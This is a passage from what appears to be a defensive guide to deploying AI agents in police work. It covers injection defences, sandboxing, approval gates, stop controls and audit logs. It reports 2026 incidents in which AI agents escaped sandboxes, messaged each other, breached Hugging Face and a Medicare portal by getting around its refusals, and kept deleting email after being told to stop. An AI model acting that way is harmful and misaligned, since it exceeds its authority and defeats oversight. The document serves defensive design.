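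Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent with no defence and 81.4 per cent with Progent. A department would have to decide whether that protection justifies using an agent that fails most ordinary tasks.

Other results from 2026 show a similar trade-off. *SPA* (2026) reports that one version of its agent, which plans first but does not track data, completed 53.0 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and let 0.4 per cent of attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped all fixed attacks but cut task completion from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent, and attacks adapted to it still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. The studies used different models and attacks, so their figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

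*AutoDojo* also found that vague requests are riskier. On banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left most decisions to the agent, and 13.9 per cent when the user specified the task fully. "Find number plates in these messages" is therefore a safer request than "see what you can find on this phone".

Completion rates could well be lower in police work. Costa and colleagues divide tasks into those whose steps are clear from the start and those in which the agent must read something before deciding what to do. The second kind made up 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 43.8 per cent of its banking tasks. Much investigative work is of the second kind, because detectives follow leads they find in the evidence. A system that never allows the next step to depend on evidence would block many legitimate leads along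 with planted instructions.

One way around this is to work in stages. The agent reads the phone under a fixed plan and reports that a message mentions a second van. The detective reads the original message, decides whether to believe it, and starts a new plan that includes a search for that van. This interrupts the detective more often, but a person has read the message before the agent acts on it.

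### False facts without instructions

Separation and tracking can keep an agent from following instructions hidden in a message, but they don't verify whether the message is true. Suppose the suspect saves a note on his phone saying that his neighbour borrowed the grey van on the night of the second burglary. The note contains no instructions, so a filter has nothing to detect. The tag shows that the claim came from the phone, but an agent that correctly summarises the phone's contents will still repeat it.

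Detectives have always had to deal with planted evidence, and misleading text does not always change a model's conclusions. Breitinger and colleagues cite a study in which comments claiming that someone had already checked a piece of code made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. An agent adds a danger because the detective may read only its summary, which can easily turn "a note on the phone says the neighbour had the van" into "the neighbour had the van".

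Comparing a claim with separate evidence can help an agent detect a false note. In the rhinoceros experiment, the model first received the photographs' labels and the false note but not the images. When Breitinger and colleagues added a tool for viewing the images, one of the two models they tried reported that the note contradicted them. The burglary agent could similarly check the note from the phone against plate reads and the van's registration. It should also quote the note, name the file it came from and say when the phone created it.

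Such checks are weaker against a liar who knows the area. If the neighbour's own car passed a camera near one of the burglaries, a planted message containing his number plate would satisfy the rule in step 4, and the search for his details would go ahead. Breitinger and colleagues advise treating a model's output as "a hypothesis to verify rather than a finding to report". Here, that would mean finding out who wrote the message, and when, before anyone visits the neighbour.

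## Isolating the agent from networks and original evidence

A detective can disprove a planted note by comparing it with other evidence, but only if nothing has altered that evidence. A file can also do damage without misleading the model, as when a malicious photograph exploits a flaw in the program that opens it and runs the suspect's code on a police computer. The policy check examines the agent's tool calls, so it would not detect code that runs without making one.

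A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. If the agent opens the photograph in a well-built sandbox, the suspect's code can reach little beyond a few other files from the same phone.

### Three boundaries

| Boundary | What it stops | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Code in a photograph takes over the records system or opens another case's files | The code sends out whatever is in the sandbox over an open connection |
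| Which networks it can reach | The agent emails witness statements to a stranger or attacks another organisation's website | The agent edits the evidence |
| Which files it can change | The agent deletes or rewrites messages from the phone | The agent copies them |

A police force needs all three boundaries because each leaves a gap on its own. If it made the phone's data read-only but left the agent connected to the internet, a suspect could not destroy the evidence through the agent but might still obtain a witness's address.

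The safest way to set the network boundary is to block every connection and then permit the few that the task needs. The sandbox that opens the phone's photographs needs no connections. The harness can run outside the sandbox, pass files in, collect the results and handle all contact with the model. To use the mapping service, the harness can send one address at a time to a single approved destination.

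The force should also enforce the file boundary from outside the sandbox. An instruction in the prompt not to edit the evidence would affect only the model and would not restrain the suspect's code.

### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

Engineers commonly build the first boundary in one of three ways.

| Type | How it separates programs | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
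| Container | Gives a program its own view of files and networks, but shares the host computer's operating system | A flaw in the shared system can expose the host and every other container on it | Low: starts in about a second, and one server can run many |
| Virtual machine | Runs a complete operating system of its own on simulated hardware | A flaw in the software that simulates the hardware can let code out, though such flaws are rarer | Moderate: needs more memory and often takes several seconds to start |
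| Separate computer | Shares no processor, memory or disk with other work | It can still attack anything on the same network | High: the force must buy it, maintain it and wipe it between cases |

A virtual machine is a sensible default for files from a suspect. A container is enough for code the force wrote itself, such as a program that sorts plate reads by time. A separate computer makes sense when officers expect malicious software, for example on a suspected hacker's laptop.

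This ranking assumes that administrators set up each option properly. A virtual machine with open internet access and a folder shared with the records system would protect less than a container with neither.

### From the seized phone to the case file

The agent should never connect to the phone itself. An examiner extracts the phone's data into a file, and the phone goes into the evidence store. The extraction file becomes the master copy, which the agent can't access either.

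The examiner then makes a working copy and checks its hash, a short string that software calculates from every bit of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long, and changing one letter in one message would change it completely. If the master and working copies have the same hash, they are identical for all practical purposes. The force must store the hash where the agent cannot change it, because anyone who could replace both the file and its hash could hide an alteration.

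A matching hash does not show that the extraction captured everything or that the messages are true. The hash also applies to the extraction file rather than the phone. A phone often has to be running while an examiner copies it, and its software keeps changing files, so a second extraction may well have a different hash.

Next, the force mounts the working copy read-only, which makes the files available to a computer but prevents any change to them. Read-only mounting would not have stopped the false report of disk corruption in the rhinoceros experiment, because the model saved it in a folder meant for new files. The force should therefore keep the agent's output apart from the evidence and label it clearly.

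The photographs and documents open in a temporary virtual machine because any of them could be malicious. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began when the company's own software processed a malicious dataset, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Police software that opens whatever a suspect saved faces much the same risk.

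Suppose the phone holds 6,000 such files and a virtual machine takes five seconds to start. Using a new machine for every file would add more than eight hours. Batches of 100 would cut this to five minutes, but a malicious file could tamper with the results from the other 99 in its batch. The force could process ordinary photographs in batches and open each file of an unusual type in its own machine.

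Results leave the sandbox through a channel that accepts only a fixed form, which might list each finding's source file name and hash, any number plate and a short quotation. Software outside the sandbox rejects anything that does not match the form, then searches the read-only copy of the evidence for the quotation. If the suspect's code has taken over the sandbox and invented a message, the software will not find the quotation. This check can't confirm a claim about what a photograph shows, so the detective has to look at the picture.

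Finally, the software destroys the virtual machine so that hidden code cannot remain there for the next case. If a check has failed, the force should instead disconnect and preserve the machine, because it may contain evidence of an attack. Either way, the force should record the software versions and settings so that a defence expert can repeat the work.

### Credentials and logs

Sandboxes sometimes fail, so their contents matter. At Hugging Face, the servers that processed datasets also held credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud services. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first ran commands on those servers on 11 July. By the next day, the agents had collected credentials across four regions and gained administrator-level or similar access to several groups of servers.

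Software outside the sandbox should therefore hold the burglary agent's tokens and add the right one to a request after the policy check approves it. Code that takes over the sandbox can then request a plate search, but it cannot take the token and use it elsewhere. If a token leaks, its short lifetime limits the damage.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents should not have write access to logs. Software outside the sandbox should record each request and reply. If the agent kept its own log, code that took over the agent could leave out important searches. Hugging Face relied on such records afterwards, and Axios reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events. A log at the boundary does not record what happens inside the sandbox, so the host computer should also monitor which programs start and which files they open. Courts will also want proof that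 nobody altered the log later.

### How isolation failed in 2026

The incidents that companies and governments disclosed in 2026 show how isolation can fail, but a police force can't use them to estimate how likely its own agent is to break out. None involved a police agent, and several involved unreleased models running with fewer safeguards than public products have.

The intrusion at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own cyber-security tests, which asked agents to exploit software flaws. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. Agents exploited flaws in this service to get online and leave messages for one another, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained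 administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, although OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The breach was partly a software failure, because some of the flaws were previously unknown, but OpenAI had also decided what the sandboxes could reach and which safeguards to switch on. Its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of those systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found its ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. A police product with similar safeguards may therefore be much less prone to this behaviour, though the figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluation.

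OpenAI staff also failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a package service outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and agents were online again by 8 July.

OpenAI's remedies include more isolated sandboxes and network controls meant to stop one compromised service from opening a path to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI now tests these boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A police force could reasonably pause the agent first and check the alert afterwards, since a burglary search can usually wait half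 an hour.

The agents also used sandboxes belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, who told Reuters that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code in them and that Modal's own isolation held. Modal has an interest in that explanation, but OpenAI also says the weakness was in the customer's application. The remedy is to require a login and keep checking that it remains in place. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends automated or continuous checks for "configuration drift", where a system's settings move away from the approved ones.

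Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and that one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Before a police force tests its own agent by attacking it, it should confirm that the test network has no connection to live systems.

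### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Medicare incident of 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was doing ordinary research on public medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

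The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server, according to OpenAI's notification email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the email and draws on documents that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence of a broader compromise.

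The slow discovery is more worrying. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. It sent the notice by email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without that email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The company was spending over US$500,000 a day reviewing past activity, which is a strong reason to monitor agents while they work.

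The government responded by having the old portal's data moved to its better-protected open-data site. It also ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Albanese said companies would have to report such incidents and a new regulator could impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. That duty does not exist yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations ask officials to consider reporting rules but set no start date, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The review's findings remain unpublished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian.

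The incident shows that police need more than a list of approved websites. Such a list would stop the burglary agent from trying to get into an insurer's website to identify the van's owner. But the Medicare portal would probably have been on the other agent's list, because that agent was researching medical spending and had a good reason to visit it. The force should also restrict what the agent can send to each approved site, for example by letting it only fill in a fixed search form. If the site refuses a request, the agent should stop and tell the detective.

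### Where to run the system

A department can run the agent on its own computers ("on-premises"), in a cloud service reserved for public bodies, or in the vendor's cloud.

| Location | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On-premises | The department controls the computers and every connection to them | It must buy the hardware, fix software flaws and watch for intruders, and some leading models are not available to install |
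| Government cloud | Specialists maintain computers and buildings designed for official data | The department can still set permissions or network rules wrongly, and may have fewer models to choose from |
| Vendor cloud | The department can start quickly and leave most maintenance to the vendor | The vendor's staff and suppliers may have access to the data, and one fault could expose many agencies |

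Running the agent on premises suits a department with a capable security team and material that must not leave the building, such as informants' files. A small department with one part-time administrator may be safer in a government cloud, because a server it maintains itself could go unpatched and be easier to attack. OpenAI has far more technical staff than any police department, and its agents still broke out of sandboxes on infrastructure it managed.

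Using a cloud service also divides responsibility for isolation between the provider and the customer. According to Modal, the provider's isolation worked, but the customer left its own access point open. A police contract should therefore state who sets the network rules, who checks them and who can stop the agent at night. The department should also find out whether the vendor sends case material to another company's model, since that would take evidence outside the vendor's cloud.

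Some vendors of on-premises products promise that data will stay inside the department's firewall. A firewall controls traffic between networks, so it can help block outsiders and prevent evidence from leaving. But it does not limit which of the department's records an agent may open for a burglary case. If the agent uses a department-wide account, it can open all of them, whether it runs in the vendor's cloud or at the police station. A detective could then use it to look up a former romantic partner's address without any data crossing the firewall.

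An agent inside the firewall may even reach more systems than an agent outside it. Older internal systems sometimes accept requests from any computer on the same network, on the assumption that everyone there is trustworthy. The Medicare portal was open to the public, but it had a similar weakness because the agent could get in without a private account or password. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to replace or isolate such legacy systems where they can. Cyber Daily reports that the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also give general advice to remove unnecessary access paths.

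The department can put the agent on a separate section of its network, where it can reach only the gateway that runs the policy check. An administrator can test this by trying to connect from that section to every other internal system, including any that staff have forgotten, such as an old custody database. If a connection succeeds, the agent can reach that system too.

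## Which actions need human approval

An agent can stay within its case, its sandbox and its section of the network and still send a mistaken patrol alert, like the one about the delivery van. A force needs a person to check actions like this before the agent takes them.

An approval gate is a point at which the system stops until an authorised person approves or refuses a proposed action. Gates take up officers' time, and in experiments people approve many actions they should refuse. A force therefore has to choose which actions need approval and which to allow or forbid outright.

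### Sorting actions by consequence and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators should decide when an agent needs approval, and should never leave this to the agent. A model that has misread a burglary report may see no reason to ask for help, and a planted message could claim that the detective has already agreed. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they leave the sorting to each organisation. For an investigative agent, a reasonable version would be:

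| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can police undo it? | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read case material | Exposes people already in the case | They cannot undo the exposure, but the material is unchanged | May proceed within the case's scope |
| Search a sensitive database | Exposes people outside the case | No | May proceed within approved limits, and must ask to go beyond them |
| Draft a document | Little until somebody relies on it | Yes | May proceed, but an officer checks it before use |
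| Change a police record | Later officers may act on a false entry | Usually, if the system keeps the old version | Must ask; barred from deleting records |
| Contact an outside body | Reveals the investigation or personal data | No | Must ask; needs two approvers to send sensitive data |
| Trigger action against a person | An innocent person may be stopped or arrested | No | Needs two approvers; barred from ordering an arrest |

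Engineers can misjudge whether an action is reversible if they consider only the computer system. A search that shows an officer where a driver sleeps doesn't change the database, but the officer can't unlearn that information. A false record is easy to correct once someone notices it, but the correction doesn't undo any stop that officers made because of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee grandmother who was wrongly jailed for nearly six months because of a facial recognition result.

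Labels in police records can also do lasting harm. According to the University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers*, the UK's data protection regulator criticised London's Gang Matrix, a database of alleged gang members, for unfairly labelling young black men as high-risk. The Metropolitan Police has since discontinued it. The problem was flawed scoring rather than an AI agent, but an agent allowed to add such labels without approval could spread them faster.

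Drafting by an AI agent is low-risk only if the officer checks the draft properly. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, an article about court cases, distinguishes between reading a document and finding it reasonable, and checking it against the underlying evidence. Checking against the evidence takes longer, so a force that counts the time saved on drafting should subtract the time spent checking.

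*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can apply such a table. The software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. A police force would do better to refuse actions that nobody has classified, because a detective working at 2 a.m. is poorly placed to judge a tool that the force's administrators have never assessed.

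For the burglary agent's five tools, the rules would be:

| Tool | Without asking | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Plate-reader search | The three approved times and places | A longer period, a wider area or a search beyond the case budget |
| Police records search | The case records it has permission to read | A person new to the case, such as the van's keeper |
| Seized-phone reader | The messages and dates in the approved plan | Other parts of the phone, such as medical messages |
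| Preservation-request drafter | Write the draft | An officer checks and sends the request |
| Patrol alert | Prepare the text | The detective and a supervisor outside the case both approve |

The detective can approve most of these requests herself, but extra searches for one person or plate still go to a supervisor.

### What happens at the gate

Suppose the agent proposes an alert asking patrols in one district to look for the grey van and report its location.

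1. Software outside the model saves the exact text, the recipients and the expiry time, and calculates a hash of them.
2. The screen shows the detective her original request, the exact alert and its likely effect. It also shows the evidence behind the alert, with links to the reports and plate reads.
3. She approves or refuses this one alert. Her approval works once and lapses after, say, 15 minutes.
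4. The supervisor reviews the same saved alert separately.
5. Just before sending it, the software checks that the hash still matches and that the detective is still assigned to the case. If the agent has added a second district or changed "report its location" to "stop the van", the approvals are void and the process starts again.

The evidence in step 2 could save the delivery driver. If the screen shows the agent's search times beside the sentence in the report about when the householder came home, the detective has a good chance of spotting the mistake. A summary such as "vehicle linked to two burglaries" would hide the mistake.

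The approval gate also needs to show earlier steps when they change what an action means. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. A police agent could similarly use confidential witness statements to write a "case summary" for an insurer.

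Hossain and colleagues therefore use separate software to record where each file came from, without relying on the agent's account. In their tests, the software detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, so the reviewer would still receive no warning about roughly one in ten. When the software also blocked suspect actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

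A refusal needs to cover other ways of getting the same result as well as the exact action on the screen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a person denies permission. If the detective refuses the alert, the agent should not be able to email the same description to the patrol sergeant. The gate can prevent this by blocking every tool that contacts patrols until the detective restarts that part of the work.

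### How well people review an agent's proposals

Automation bias and approval fatigue can undermine an approval gate. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they start accepting them without much thought.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six legitimate actions and six that broke the user's limits.

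| What the reviewer saw | Prohibited actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, original limits and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging that information around the action's consequence brought a further gain, but this could be due to chance, and the analysis was exploratory. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the actions they should have refused.

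*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar weakness in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve or block each action blocked only 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones. Some excessive actions looked helpful, and 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Police reviewers could face the same difficulty, because an unnecessary search of a suspect's relatives can look like thorough work.

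These volunteers had little at stake and no relevant training. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Evidence of this bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, so the laboratory figures may overstate how often trained detectives would approve a bad action.

Studies of police have mixed results. In a triple-blind experiment by Adams and colleagues, 92 police supervisors made 354 assessments of 80 reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22 per cent. The supervisors were willing to reject reports, but the lower accuracy they noticed did not lead them to approve fewer of the AI-assisted ones.

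In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers on a mock system that recommended where to intercept fleeing suspects. The officers placed more trust in advice that matched their professional judgement, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explaining the advice had no significant effect. Human approval therefore offers some protection against a strange recommendation, but very little against one that is plausible and wrong. A detective who already suspects the van's keeper may well approve an alert that names him.

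Field research on live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, is more worrying. Computer Weekly reports that Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", meaning officers tended to approach people the system had matched, even when the match was wrong. None of this police research tested approval of an agent's tool calls. The College of Policing has been recruiting at least 120 people with law-enforcement or intelligence experience for a study of AI-assisted risk assessment, which may fill part of this gap.

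Human review can also make an accurate system's results less accurate. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people using a face-matching system often missed its errors and overruled many of its correct decisions. They did better with the system's help, but consistently worse than the system alone. Approval may still be worthwhile in police work because it makes an officer responsible for the decision, but a force should not assume that it always improves accuracy.

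### Fewer prompts, independent reviewers and planted errors

Fatigue from repeated prompts is a good reason to ask for approval less often. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative.

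One way to reduce approval prompts is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask only before it affects anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84 per cent. For a detective who faced 100 prompts a day and took 33 seconds over each, the same cut would reduce the time spent on them from 55 minutes to about nine. This approach would be safe only if the administrator had set up the sandbox correctly.

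Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In one of Yan's groups, a model screened the actions first and sent people only ten, including all seven excessive ones. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the excessive actions, no better than the people who reviewed all 18. Another group wrote standing rules for what the assistant could do. They received 10.9 prompts on average, but their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved each action. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Yan's session was too short to measure the fatigue that builds up over months, but the results suggest that a force should set firm rules itself and not expect each detective to write them.

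The detective could also approve a whole plan, such as the three plate searches, instead of every step. This works well while the agent follows the plan. If the agent finds a new lead, it should request approval again before pursuing it, since approval of the three searches doesn't cover a fourth.

Reviewers may do better if they form their own view before seeing the system's. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 members of the public compared a suspect's face with three candidates, each with a random "confidence score". On a seven-point scale, they rated the face with the highest score 4.21 for similarity and the one with the lowest 3.20. Some fingerprint examiners recommend hiding such scores and shuffling the candidates.

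*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a related effect on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. The supervisor reviewing the patrol alert could therefore get the burglary reports first and write down when each break-in probably happened before the screen shows the times the agent searched. This might take ten minutes, which is reasonable for an alert but not for every plate search.

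This separation matters for two-person approval. In the best group in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers approved 24.2 per cent of bad actions. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes, both would approve only 5.9 per cent (0.242²). The real improvement would be smaller if they read the same misleading summary, because they would be likely to make the same mistake. A second reviewer also causes delay and wrongful refusals. If each independently approved 85.8 per cent of legitimate actions, both would approve only 73.6 per cent, which is another reason to reserve two-person approval for the most serious steps.

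The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several AI agents could jointly approve moderate-stakes actions. But when a police force requires two approvers, both should be people, because agents built on the same model may miss the same errors and no agent can take responsibility for a wrongful stop.

A force can also check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting test errors, such as a proposed alert with the wrong time in it. If a reviewer misses 24 per cent of bad proposals, she would miss at least one of ten planted errors about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.758^10). The software has to block the test alert even if she approves it. Tests should be rare, or officers may start to dismiss real problems as tests. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used a similar method, including unnecessary data in five of its 20 permission questions,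 but its purpose was to study people's choices and it does not establish that planted errors make police more careful.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds two measures that take less work. Reviewers should give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and an auditor should check a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. The reason needs to cite evidence, as in "both plate reads fall within the break-in times", because a reviewer can type "looks fine" without opening the evidence.

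Training could help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy responded more than the general public did to sound reasons for confidence, such as a system's testing and error rates. An approval gate could show how often past alerts of the same kind were wrong.

Human approval is worth requiring for actions that police cannot undo, but the results are too weak for approval to replace limits on what the agent can do. An approver who misses one bad alert in four will let far fewer through if the agent can send three alerts a week than if it can send 300.

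### Stopping the agent safely

Sometimes a person or the software needs to stop the whole agent rather than refuse one action. Instructing the model may not be enough to stop it. Yan cites an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email and continued after she told it to stop. The stop control therefore has to work outside the model, by refusing its tool calls.

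A rate limit is the simplest automatic control. A burglary agent might be allowed 20 searches a minute and 300 a day, with a pause at either limit. This limits the damage from a fast mistake but can miss a slow one, so the software should also look for unusual behaviour. It could pause the agent after five refused requests in a row, or after a search for someone with no link to the case. The right numbers depend on how the force's detectives normally work. If the agent pauses every hour for no good reason, officers will press "continue" without checking, as they do with approval prompts.

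Suppose the agent suddenly requests the home addresses of 12 people who do not appear in the burglary case. A safe stop would go like this:

1. The policy check refuses all further calls from the agent and its sub-agents.
2. The authorisation server revokes their tokens, and the gate cancels any approvals they have not yet used.
3. Software saves the agent's plan, results and unfinished drafts in a read-only copy, so that someone can investigate the cause.
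4. The screen lists every action that has already taken effect outside the system. If a patrol alert has gone out, a dispatcher has to cancel it by radio.
5. The detective continues by hand, using a list of the searches the agent had finished and those it had not.

Stopping halfway through a change can itself do damage. If the agent is paused while merging two records, one person's convictions could end up in the other's file. The database should treat the merge as a single operation that either finishes or leaves both records as they were.

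Officers also need to know how to do the work without the agent. A force could have each detective complete one plate search and one preservation request by hand every few months. Without that practice, a supervisor may hesitate to stop a misbehaving agent because nobody remembers the manual procedure.

A person should decide when to restart an agent that has been stopped, after finding out what went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one that worked. If the agent began making unusual requests after a software update, the force can go back to the previous version while the vendor investigates.

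### Emergency access

Suppose a witness sees a man force a child into the grey van at 6 p.m. The normal limits would allow plate searches only around the burglaries, and the child could die while officers wait for a supervisor to approve a wider search. The six agencies' guidance has no procedure for such an emergency, but a force could build most of one from the expiry timers and access records the guidance recommends.

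The detective declares an emergency and enters the number of the witness's call. The system immediately allows a county-wide search for that one plate for 60 minutes and notifies the duty inspector. The informant files stay closed because nothing suggests that they would help find the van. The patrol alert still needs approval, but the inspector can give it alone by phone. The extra access ends automatically at 7 p.m., and only the inspector can extend it.

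The agent must not be able to declare an emergency itself. Otherwise, a message planted on a seized phone about a child in danger could unlock a search of the whole county. If the agent finds a message that may be genuine, it should show it to the detective at once and let her decide whether to declare an emergency.

Someone outside the detective's chain of command should review each use, ideally by the next working day. The reviewer should check that the emergency call exists, that the searches concerned that emergency, and that the detective had good reason to act at the time, even if the call later turned out to be false. The force should then delete any plate reads it has no lawful reason to keep.

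The software should also check that the incident number given for emergency access is real and count how often each officer uses emergency access. Without these checks, it would be the obvious way for an officer to track a former partner. If many officers use it every week, the ordinary limits are probably too tight, or approvals are taking too long.

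## Logs that courts and auditors can use

An audit log is a protected record of who or what did something, when, under whose authority and with what result. Anyone reviewing an emergency search needs to know what the agent did and why the system allowed it. A defence lawyer may need the same information a year later to find out how police came to suspect her client. Neither would learn much from a login record showing only that an account opened the plate database at 10:03.

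### What an entry should contain

The log needs an entry for every tool call, including those the policy check refuses. The entry for the burglary agent's plate search near the second address might look like this:

| Question | Entry 3, 10:03:17 |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Detective 4417: "Find vehicles linked to the three burglaries" |
| Which agent acted? | Burglary agent 2, with the exact versions of its model, harness and prompt |
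| Under what authority? | Token T-881, valid from 10:00 to 10:15; assignment to the case confirmed at 10:03:16 |
| For what purpose? | Case B-1093, "identify a vehicle" |
| What did it search? | Six cameras near the second address, 21:00 to 21:30 on the night of the burglary |
| What came back? | 417 reads, saved as file R-3 with its hash; 834 of the case's 5,000 reads now used |
| What did the system refuse? | Nothing in this call; entry 2 records a refused search |
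| Who approved it? | Nobody; rule 12 in version 14 of the force's rules allows it without approval |

The last answer matters even though no person was involved, because an auditor who found the box empty could not tell whether the search needed no approval or the system had lost the record of approval. For a patrol alert, the entry would name both approvers and include the text and evidence each of them saw.

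Refusals are worth recording because several in a row may be the first sign of a planted message or of an officer testing what she can get away with.

A single request can leave traces in the authorisation server, the policy check, two sub-agents and three databases. Such fragmented logs add to the accountability problems that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe. A force can reduce the problem by giving everything that follows from one request the same reference number and synchronising the systems' clocks. The agencies also want logs to show tool results in a form people can read. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly warns in *When should we provide copies of logs to others?* that confusing logs could hinder an investigation.

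### Why rerunning the agent is not enough

A lawyer who gives the agent the same request again may not see it repeat its original actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that identical prompts can lead to different actions because models have a random element and the text and systems around them change. The chance of an exact repeat falls with each step. If a model would repeat each choice 98 per cent of the time, and the choices were independent, a run of 40 steps would come out the same only about 45 per cent of the time (0.98^40).

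The data will have changed too. If the county deletes plate reads after 30 days, the same search six months later will find nothing. The vendor may also have withdrawn that version of the model.

The force therefore has to save the inputs and results of each tool call when it happens. In the delivery van case, an expert could compare the saved inputs with the burglary report and find the mistake without getting the model to repeat it.

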